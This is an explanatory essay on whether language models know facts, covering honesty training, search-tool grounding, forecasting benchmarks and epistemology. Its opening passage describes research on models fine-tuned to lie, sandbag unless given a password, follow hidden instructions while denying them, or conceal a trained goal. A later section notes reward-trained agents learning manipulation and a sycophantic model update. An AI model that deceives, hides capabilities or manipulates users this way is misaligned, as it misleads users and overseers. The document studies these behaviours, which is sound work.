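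The researchers used five settings. Two involved the public release of Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one, it gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user mentioned a harmful purpose, but answered the same questions correctly otherwise. In the other, it played roles such as a campaign worker under pressure to lie. The other three settings used models that Anthropic had fine-tuned to lie or to conceal what they could do. One did its best on mathematics problems only when the prompt contained a password, another followed encrypted instructions and denied knowing of any, and the last hid a goal it had acquired in training.

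The best training method used examples unrelated to these settings. In one, a car-repair assistant is instructed to play down dangerous faults, but admits that it has deceptive instructions when a user asks. Training on such examples raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as computer code had much less effect, so the models weren't simply forgetting how to lie. The starting rate of 27% is a poor guide to everyday use, because Wang and colleagues had picked questions on which the models often lied. Progress was smallest with the model that hid its goal, which answered honestly only 36% of the time after the same kind of training.

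The researchers also tried to detect lies. When they asked a model whether one of its own statements contained a falsehood, it rated a lie as more suspect than an honest statement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 88%. They also tried probes on the activations, but dropped them after poor results in early tests. However, none of the models had learned to defend its lies consistently when questioned, and one that had would probably be harder to catch.

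The honesty training contained no information about the test questions. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that the models had been lying, since a model that answers better after such training must already have had the information. For the same reason, the training can't correct a mistaken belief. Suppose a model has the right answer stored for 80 of 100 questions and a wrong one for the other 20, and reports what it has stored only half the time. Perfect honesty would raise its score from about 40 to 80, leaving the other 20 answers wrong.

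Honesty could make an answer worse. A model might have stored Sydney as Australia's capital and learned to say "Canberra" only because raters liked that answer. Training it to say what it believes could then make it answer "Sydney". Asking it whether it was lying wouldn't reveal the error, because it would believe its answer. Correcting the belief takes evidence from outside the model, such as an atlas.

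## Do search, code and experiments connect a model to the facts?

Developers can connect a model to tools that let it look things up or run code. When the model writes a search query or a piece of code in an agreed format, the program around it runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is reading. The model then continues from that text. Its weights don't change, so it learns nothing that outlasts the conversation, but its next words can depend on information that was never in its training data.

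### One question through a search tool

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra. The answer is 1927, when parliament left Melbourne for a provisional building in Canberra. The present Parliament House opened in 1988. A system with a search tool could end up with the wrong year like this:

| Step | What happens | Where the error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model searches for "Parliament House Canberra opening" | The query is about the building, but the question was about the move |
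| Retrieved page | The search engine returns an accurate page on the present building | A page on the 1927 move ranks lower |
| Extracted claim | The model takes the year 1988 from the page | It treats the building's opening as parliament's arrival |
| Answer | The model writes that parliament moved in 1988 | Even with the right page, it might write a year it had memorised |
| Citation | The model links the page | The page is real and mentions 1988, but doesn't support the sentence |

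The page in this example is accurate, but search engines also return pages that are outdated or wrong, and a model can mislead the user by repeating them faithfully. A search also runs only if the model starts one, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer may never look it up.

Small error rates add up over such a chain. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only about 77% of the time. The answer can still be correct when a step fails. For example, a model that had memorised "1927" might give that year but link to the page about the 1988 building, and only a reader who opened the link would notice the mistake.

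Search works very well for short questions with one fixed answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Working from memory, o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the same questions wrong. About 3% of the benchmark's answers are probably mistaken, so there is little room left to improve. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports that search tools help, though it points out that Google designed the new benchmark and has the top-scoring model.

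### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues designed a test to be hard even for models that can search, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim, and another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Except on the programming questions, an automatic judge took up to five claims from each answer, searched for the cited sources and read their full text where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it.

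One model generated the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but SimpleQA was designed to include only questions whose answers don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper existed would have accepted this claim.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0%, and with search 30.2%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning went from 53.8% to 38.2%. The published rates for the research questions also show how many claims failed each check:

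| System | No such source | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search nearly eliminated invented sources for both Claude and GPT-5.2, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a real source still went beyond what the source contained. Fan and colleagues think one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They also found that Claude cited encyclopaedic pages more often than GPT-5.2 did, and research papers less often, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

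With search, the share of Claude's claims whose content failed the check fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes unsupported content as having fallen "much less" than invented sources. This is true in relative terms, since content failures fell by 65% and missing sources by 82%, but in percentage points content failures fell more, by 54 against 32. Search therefore improves the content of Claude's answers more than the article suggests, though nearly 30% of Claude's claims still lack support.

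Search didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, though both increases are small enough to be chance. But Claude's legal rate fell by 12 points and GPT-5.2's programming rate halved, which suggests that the value of search in both fields depends on how a particular model uses it.

Like other measures of context grounding, these rates measure how often a source supports a claim, not how often the claim is true. Answering without search is an especially hard test, because the model has to recall from memory which document contains each claim. A doctor who knows the correct dose of a drug might also struggle to name a document that states it.

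The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the source existed, but only 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time. The judge's rates could therefore be several points off, but its errors would have to differ greatly between conditions to account for Claude's improvement.

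Outside programming, hallucinations became more common as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer turned up again later, because the model reads its earlier answers as part of the prompt and can treat a false reference in them much like evidence. In programming, the rate tended to fall, probably because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

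In a separate experiment without long answers, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented paintings and papers and others about real but obscure things. The models often declined to answer the questions about invented things but guessed at those about real ones. Models most need to search when asked about obscure real things, such as a painting in a local gallery, because the training texts may mention them enough to make an answer seem possible without supplying the facts.

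Companies have reported much lower error rates. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. About three hours after the first archived version, the figure was 2%, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. These changes raised the reported improvement from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI described such changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. A rate of 2% doesn't contradict the HalluHard results, because every such rate depends on the questions and on what counts as an error.

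### When the page contradicts the model

A search result can correct a model's mistake only if the model follows the page rather than its memory. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested whether post-training makes models do this. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and collected 1,089 facts it could state from memory. For each fact, they then gave the model a text that contradicted it. Of the replies that gave either the remembered answer or the text's answer, 55.8% gave the text's.

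They trained nine versions of this model and repeated the test:

| Training | Versions | Change in share following the text (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with various rewards | 5 | +0.4 to +3.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no conflicting texts | 1 | +2.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, some conflicting texts | 2 | +4.4 and +6.2 |
| DPO | 1 | +8.7 |

DPO training used pairs of answers in which the preferred answer followed the text. On new questions of the same kind as those in training, it raised the share of answers that followed the text from 58.6% to 96.4%.

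GRPO training with a reward for correct answers raised the model's score on questions with accurate documents from 0.44 to 0.56. The model got better at finding answers in a text, but not much better at following a text that contradicted its memory. Only one GRPO version received a reward for giving the text's answer when it conflicted with memory, and it gained just 0.8 points. For about 61% of the training questions Gupta and Gupta examined, all the attempts in a group got the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. A short round of training on worked examples beforehand barely changed this, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

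Before any of this training, Gupta and Gupta looked for a "grounding direction" in the starting model. They calculated it the same way as a simple truth direction, but from answers that followed the text and answers that followed memory. Adding this direction to the starting model's activations recovered 35% of DPO's gain without causing side effects above their thresholds. Subtracting it removed most of the DPO model's gain and nearly all of one fine-tuned model's gain.

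They also searched each trained model for the eight attention heads, out of 336, that mattered most when text and memory conflicted. In every model they examined, at least seven of the eight were the same as in the starting model. The eight heads that mattered most in a comparable test of recall from memory were entirely different. Training seems mainly to have strengthened the model's existing mechanism for following the text.

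The evidence for this is good in a narrow setting. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and had already been through instruction training, so the mechanism may not have come from pretraining. Subtracting the direction also made the models more likely to give neither answer, which makes those results harder to interpret. The nine recipes differed in data and amount of training as well as method, so the table can't show that DPO is inherently better than GRPO. Gupta and Gupta cite other work in which reinforcement learning improved grounding because the reward directly targeted the use of evidence.

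The researchers had altered the facts in these tests, so the answer that followed the text was usually false. Suppose a page and a model's memory disagree and exactly one of them is right. If the page is right 90% of the time, the DPO model, which follows the page 96.4% of the time, is right 87% of the time, compared with 57% for the starting model. If the page is right only 30% of the time, because the search engine has returned rumours, the DPO model is right 31% of the time and the starting model 47%. Training a model to follow its sources makes it more accurate only if the sources are good or the model can tell which ones are bad.

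### Results that no writer chose

A search engine usually returns something a person wrote, but other tools return results that nobody wrote down beforehand. If a model writes a program to count the days between 9 May 1927 and 9 May 1988, the computer returns 22,281, whatever anyone believes. A model can't tell from its training texts whether the milk in a particular fridge has gone off, but it could read a sensor that measures the milk's acidity.

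These results also reach a language model as tokens, or as numbers that work like them, but they depend on the thing being tested rather than on what people believe about it. If the milk were fresh, the sensor would give a different reading even if everybody in the house thought it was sour. This difference doesn't neatly separate search from other tools, since a web page can carry live readings from a weather station and a laboratory report can contain a typing error.

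HalluHard's programming questions show how running code can reveal a model's mistakes. The judge looked for answers that tried to install or import packages that don't exist, or that called functions their packages don't contain. For instance, a program might call `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible name for a function that the pandas library doesn't have. Running the program would produce an error at that line, and the model could try again.

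A program that runs can still give the wrong answer. If the model wrongly enters 1988 as the year parliament arrived, the computer will still count the days from that date. Code reliably works out what follows from its inputs, but those inputs may have come from a web page or the model's memory. Similarly, an experiment can give misleading results if its sensors are in the wrong place.

### Learning from consequences

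Tools affect a single conversation, but developers can also train a model by rewarding it based on the results of its actions. David Silver of Google DeepMind and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for this in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to rewards based on human ratings because raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A rater reading a cake recipe, for example, can say whether it looks right but not how the cake tastes to the people who eat it. Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn over long periods from signals in their environment, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor.

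Silver and Sutton are concerned with errors that most people share. They suggest that a model trained to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and that one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by making predictions and checking them against the world. A system that only imitates has no such check, so Silver and Sutton expect it to become an echo chamber for what people already think. Their example of an alternative is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

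This partly answers the symmetry argument, that the same training can teach a model truths or falsehoods. Developers can write documents that call Melbourne the capital of Australia, but they can't as easily make a bridge stand when its design calculations are wrong. However, they still choose which consequences to reward.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, focused on that choice in a 2025 reply on the forum LessWrong. He argued that an agent trained on the rewards Silver and Sutton describe would learn to obtain them in ways its users would hate, including manipulation. A health assistant might raise its user's step count by suggesting that he strap the tracker to his dog. The assistant would have learned, correctly, that this raises the count. Learning from consequences favours accurate internal models of whatever affects the reward, but it doesn't train the agent to tell people what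 it has learned unless the reward depends on that too. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users had also been trained on their reactions.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, argued afterwards that imitation and experience complement each other. AlphaProof supports this view, since it started from human proofs. A model also usually gets its first right answers through imitation, and without them a reward has nothing to reinforce.

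Even accurate feedback can be hard to learn from. Most colds clear up within ten days, so a health assistant that recommends honey to everyone will get good reports whether or not honey helps. It could test this by recommending honey to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups. GRPO makes a similar comparison when it scores several answers to one question, but a person can't go through the same cold again with a different treatment. Many facts also have no consequences that an agent could learn from. For example, the results of a health assistant's advice can't show it when parliament moved to Canberra.

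### An enzyme and its discoverers

Laboratory experiments seem to offer the clearest connection between a model and the facts, because a false prediction about a molecule usually fails when tested. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But according to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

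An experiment can show that a prediction about an enzyme is correct, but not how the model arrived at it. If the essential findings were in the prompt, a correct proposal may show only that the model used them well. If they weren't, the model must have combined other results correctly, which is much stronger evidence that it had learned something general about enzymes. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same task without the group's findings.

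The laboratory would also need to count the failures. Suppose a model proposes 100 candidates and each has a 1% chance of working. At least one will work 63% of the time, and a press release about that one would make the model look far more knowledgeable than it is, because the experiments would have done most of the sorting of true from false. A model whose first or second proposal usually worked would deserve more of the credit, but to show this, the laboratory would need to record the model's proposals before testing them.

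None of this would make a discovery less real, since scientists also rely on colleagues' data and failed experiments. But how much credit the model deserves affects what to expect from it on the next problem, when no group has spent four years on the preparatory work.

### The model or the system

When a chatbot with search gives the right date for parliament's move, it isn't obvious whether the model or the larger system knows the date. Shanahan advised specifying which one is meant. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask whether representational content belongs to the base model, the momentary state of everything built around it, a planning component, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that a theory of meaning for such systems may need to let different parts acquire content through different histories.

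Philosophers have debated a human version of this question since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts its contents, and he accepted each entry as true when he wrote it.

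A file of notes that a model keeps between conversations could come close to Otto's notebook. The web is less like the notebook, because the model hasn't accepted its pages beforehand, different queries bring up different pages, and some of them are wrong. A model with search is more like a person in a library, who can find out much that she doesn't yet know.

A model with tools often tracks the truth better than the model alone. If Australia moved its capital to Melbourne next year, a model on its own would keep answering "Canberra" until developers retrained it. With a search tool, the same model could change its answer within a day, and it would do so because the capital had moved. Fresh news helps a forecasting system with search in the same way.

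The model still has to recognise that the question needs a search, choose a query, tell a page about a building from a page about a parliament, and notice when a source looks unreliable. Those abilities are in its weights, so a weaker model would give worse answers from the same web. The date itself may not be in the weights, in which case the system would lose it if someone removed the relevant pages from the search index, even though the model hadn't changed.

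## Can models predict outcomes that no text has yet reported?

A chatbot that gives 1927 as the year parliament moved to Canberra may have memorised the date or found it on a web page. It can't do either with the result of next year's election, because that result isn't in its training data or on any web page. To forecast such outcomes well, a system needs relevant information, such as how often governments lose votes or how fast oil prices move. Forecasting therefore tests what a model has learned about the world, as long as the answers haven't leaked and the model hasn't taken its forecasts from people.

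A single outcome can't show that a probability was right, so researchers average a score over many questions. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the same squared penalty can reward a model for honest confidence. In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, and the answer was yes. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 on this question, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus resolve to "no", so a program that answered 30% to every yes-or-no question would score about 0.21.

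### Bots against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program writes the other half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first among AI systems. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it for relevance. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. The system's accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' ($p = 0.41$), and neither did the accuracy of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

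The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. It acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it fairly objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, whereas these worked largely alone.

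Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answered 99 of the bots' questions in spring 2026, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The opposing team was the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. On each yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

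$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual Pros still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

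GreeneiBot2, which came first among 173 bots in the spring, runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines the results of several runs. Metaculus's own bots each use a single prompt of about 30 lines, a summary of search results and five forecasts from one model. The best of these, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th. The software around the model therefore seems to matter, but Metaculus says it doesn't know which parts of GreeneiBot2 made it successful.

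On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars making it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The bot finished ahead of hundreds of entrants, including four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Other bots came second and fifth. Questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect people who hadn't been on a particular ship. The article doesn't describe the winning bot's models or search tools. The contest covered only four months, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such wins to exhibition matches, even though its writer works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting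 bots.

### Forecasts borrowed from people

A bot that can search may find other people's forecasts. ForecastBench also supplies some, since each question taken from a market comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A bot that returned this price would score well without knowing anything about the subject.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a system would score on ForecastBench by copying the market price supplied with each question. ForecastBench converts a Brier score $B$ into an index with the formula $100\,(1-\sqrt{B})$, after adjusting for difficulty, so that always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions, and 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard scored no higher. ForecastBench's own simple bots scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1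 with it, so most of such bots' apparent skill on these questions comes from traders' forecasts.

Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the copying line, and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 4.7 points above it. Dominus found that neither lead over the market is statistically significant after correcting for having tested 527 forecasters, but argues that both deserve a separate test because other people had already singled them out. That argument works for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it was at the top of the same leaderboard. Dominus also reports that 442 of the 527 did worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day the forecast was due. That price was ten days newer and slightly more accurate, so some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw.

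The objection that models copy human forecasts is weaker for other tests. Questions about data series come without a crowd forecast to copy, and in early results in July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on them. Metaculus's bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, although they could have found a market price for a similar event. Metaculus also ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned for longer did better in all eight cases. Longer reasoning would have helped little if the bots were only repeating numbers they had found.

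Search can also uncover part of the answer. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. Few human entrants could have done this, but it is closer to looking something up than to predicting it.

### When the event supplies the reward

Developers can train a model to forecast by scoring its predictions once the outcomes are known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model this way on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. It saw the questions in date order, and only once each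 because it could have remembered the outcomes on a second pass.

The usual form of GRPO made the model overconfident because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and a group contains two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, 100% scores worse by 0.19. On average 90% is the better forecast, since $0.9 \times 0.01 < 0.1 \times 0.19$. But the division makes the two differences the same size, so training favors 100%, which scores better nine times out of ten. In the experiment, 39% of this model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues therefore removed the division in one version and used a related method, ReMax, in another.

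With another 100,000 automatically written questions added to the training, they tested the models on 1,265 later ones:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax version closed about two-fifths of the starting model's accuracy gap with the market and three-fifths of its calibration gap. It still forecast clearly worse than the market, but its disagreements with the market seem to have contained some information. In a simulation, buying or selling one share on every question according to its forecasts made $52 after costs, compared with $39 for o1. If the market's prices had been right and the bets independent, luck would typically have moved the total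 by about $14 either way. Bets on related news aren't independent, so the real margin for luck is wider.

This kind of reward is relevant to the objection that training can only teach a model what its raters believe, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If every trader and journalist expects a bill to pass and it fails, the forecasts that gave the bill the lowest chance score best. The signal is noisy, because a well-founded forecast of 90% scores poorly whenever the unlikely outcome happens, and only a large number of questions can average this out. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a reward based on one outcome can also teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises the outcome.

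*FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's searches and reasoning, and calculates the reward once each event has happened. It reports that forecasts improved over time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids the wait by rewarding small models for matching the current market price. These models beat the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reward teaches them to agree with traders even when the traders are wrong, just as human ratings can teach a model the raters' mistakes.

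### Leaked answers

Turtel and colleagues' test questions had already resolved, so their answers could leak. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens even when nobody shows the model an answer. Suppose researchers in June collect questions about whether something will happen by December, and keep only those that have already resolved. Every answer must be "yes", because none can resolve to "no" before December. Search engines also leak information, even when a date limit restricts them to old articles, because they rank those articles using later knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a search with a date limit returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

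Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and used another model to find and exclude questions with suspicious headlines. This deals with the December problem, but subtler hints may have remained. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026). The Hindustan Times article describes startups "wiping" a bot's memory by giving it snapshots of old data. The snapshots limit what the bot can look up, but its weights still contain whatever it learned in training.

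A cleaner remedy is to train a model only on text from before a set date. In 2025, Songrun He and colleagues trained two series of models this way, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, and used them to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. Portfolios based on these predictions earned about as much for the risk they took as those based on a much larger Llama model with no date limit. In this task, at least, the predictions didn't depend on knowledge of the future. The task is narrow, though, and such models have to learn language well from much less text.

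Leaks are therefore a reason to discount high scores on past questions, particularly in older studies that took fewer precautions. They can't explain the results from ForecastBench and Metaculus, where the systems submitted their forecasts before the events happened.

### Predicting experiments

Scientific results offer another test, and they are less likely to have a betting market. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues at University College London published BrainBench, a benchmark that pairs real neuroscience abstracts with versions whose results have been altered. Language models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts. The researchers used next-token prediction, counting the version to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice. The models' higher score is evidence that patterns in a scientific literature carry information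 about its next findings. But choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting a result, and altered results may be detectable because they fit badly with the methods described in the same abstract.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5 with search on predicting scores rather than choosing between outcomes. The model predicted the results of machine-learning experiments from descriptions of them, taken from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Across 79 results from 52 papers, it was off by 14.1 points on average, and its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.78. Some of that correlation probably comes from knowing which tests are easy and which are hard. An error of 14 points is also too large to show which of two methods is better in most cases, since methods often differ by only a few points.

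Machine-learning experiments give slightly different results each time, so even a perfect predictor would make some errors. *TasteVal* (2026) estimated this minimum error by running 24 experiments nine times each, and compared models with a simple baseline built on the last score. Models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the minimum. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

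Training on outcomes helps here as well. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned small models to predict which of two ideas in language processing would score higher, and they did as well as frontier models or better. The correct answers came from public leaderboards, so some models may already have read about the winning ideas. The experiments in all three of these later studies were also run on computers, and most were about AI, so a model that predicts their results well may still be poor at predicting what a drug does to a liver.

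### Patterns and causes

A sceptic can accept the live results but argue that regularities in text were enough to produce them. Metaculus reminds its bots in their prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A bot could follow this advice, look up how often similar things have happened and adjust for the latest news without any knowledge of cause and effect.

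Even if this reply is correct, a model that gives the right frequency for cases nobody has yet reported has learned something true about governments. How often they fall is a fact about them, even if the model learned it from newspapers. The reply is a stronger objection to the claim that models understand *why* governments fall. The networks trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without having learned a usable law of force, and a model could likewise get a good Brier score on political forecasts without understanding the causes.

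Conditional questions come closer to testing for causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea. Even a correct answer might not be about causes. Voters may change governments when the economy is already weakening, so a crash could follow the election without resulting from it. The institute is preparing a new test of conditional forecasts, and experts there still expect AI systems to trail the best superforecasters.

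## What evidence would separate knowledge from fluent completion?

If a bot forecasts elections well by looking up how often governments fall, people will still disagree about whether it knows anything about governments, partly because they disagree about what "knows" means. A belief can be true by luck. Someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier doesn't know the time, even though she has a decent reason for her belief. Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, and philosophers have since proposed several accounts of what such people lack. Each account suggests something researchers could test in a language model.

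### Four standards for one side effect

Lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, can cause a persistent dry cough. Suppose a model that learned this only from text, and has no search tool, says so when a user asks about side effects. Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs, so "believes" here means only that the model would give that answer.

According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, from the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, even if the subject can't show that the process is reliable. Good eyesight qualifies, unlike wishful thinking. The model meets this standard if its way of answering is usually right, but whether it is depends on how we describe that way of answering. The model might be right 98% of the time about widely prescribed drugs, 80% of the time about drugs in general and 65% of the time about medicine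 as a whole, and the answer about lisinopril belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arises for people too, but anyone who writes a benchmark has to take a position on it by choosing the questions.

In 1981, Robert Nozick proposed a sensitivity condition for knowledge, which requires that the subject wouldn't believe the claim if it were false. If lisinopril had never caused coughs, patients wouldn't have reported them, leaflets wouldn't list them and the model would probably have learned something else. So the model meets the condition for coughs, even though it learned about them indirectly. But leaflets list headache for a great many drugs, so a model might name it for almost any drug, including one that didn't cause it. That answer can be true and still fail the condition, because the model might have given it even if it were false.

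Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, prefer a safety condition, which requires that the subject couldn't easily have been wrong when forming a belief in this way. The test is whether a model would still be right after small changes that could easily have happened, such as a different wording or a question about a similar drug. Lisinopril and losartan both treat high blood pressure, but losartan rarely causes a cough. A model that names cough as a side effect of every blood-pressure drug is right about lisinopril only by luck. Goldman made a similar case famous, in which a driver happens to look at the one real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts.

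A stricter tradition holds that a subject knows something only if it can give reasons for believing it. Laurence BonJour defended this view in 1980 with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and BonJour thinks it is irrational for him to accept this belief. The model can offer more than Norman, since it can write that lisinopril blocks an enzyme that also breaks down bradykinin, a substance that may then build up and irritate the airways. But this explanation is the model's reason only if it affected the answer. Textbooks contain the explanation too, and the model might write it without having used it to reach the answer. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that whether a model's written reasoning is logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct.

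### Knowing at second hand

A pharmacy assistant who has read the leaflet but has never met a patient with the cough also got the fact from text alone. Few people would deny that she knows it. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that people say "I know my birthday because my parents told me", and they treat what others tell them as knowledge unless something makes them doubt it.

The assistant and the model may do about equally well on reliability, sensitivity and safety, because both depend on accurate leaflets. She has an advantage in giving reasons, because she can say where she read about the cough, get the leaflet out again and check whether it covers the right drug. A model working from memory is poor at naming a document that supports its claim, as the HalluHard results without search showed. She has also had other kinds of cough, so the word "cough" has for her the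 direct grounding that Harnad thought some words must have.

How much her advantage matters depends on an old dispute about testimony. Followers of David Hume hold that a hearer needs evidence that the speaker is reliable. Followers of Thomas Reid hold that the hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason for doubt. By Reid's standard, taking in text uncritically doesn't by itself rule out knowledge, though a model would still have to respond to reasons for doubt. By Hume's, the model would need some way to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, and it could get evidence of reliability from how well different texts agree.

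We can also ask whether a user gains knowledge by reading the model's answer. The post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people have to hear each other's words as assertions because most of what they say is difficult to verify. An example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey points the other way. A teacher privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from good textbooks, and her pupils seem to gain knowledge she lacks. If Lackey is right, a user could learn about the cough from a model that believes nothing, provided its answers are reliable enough.

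### Judgement and its imitation

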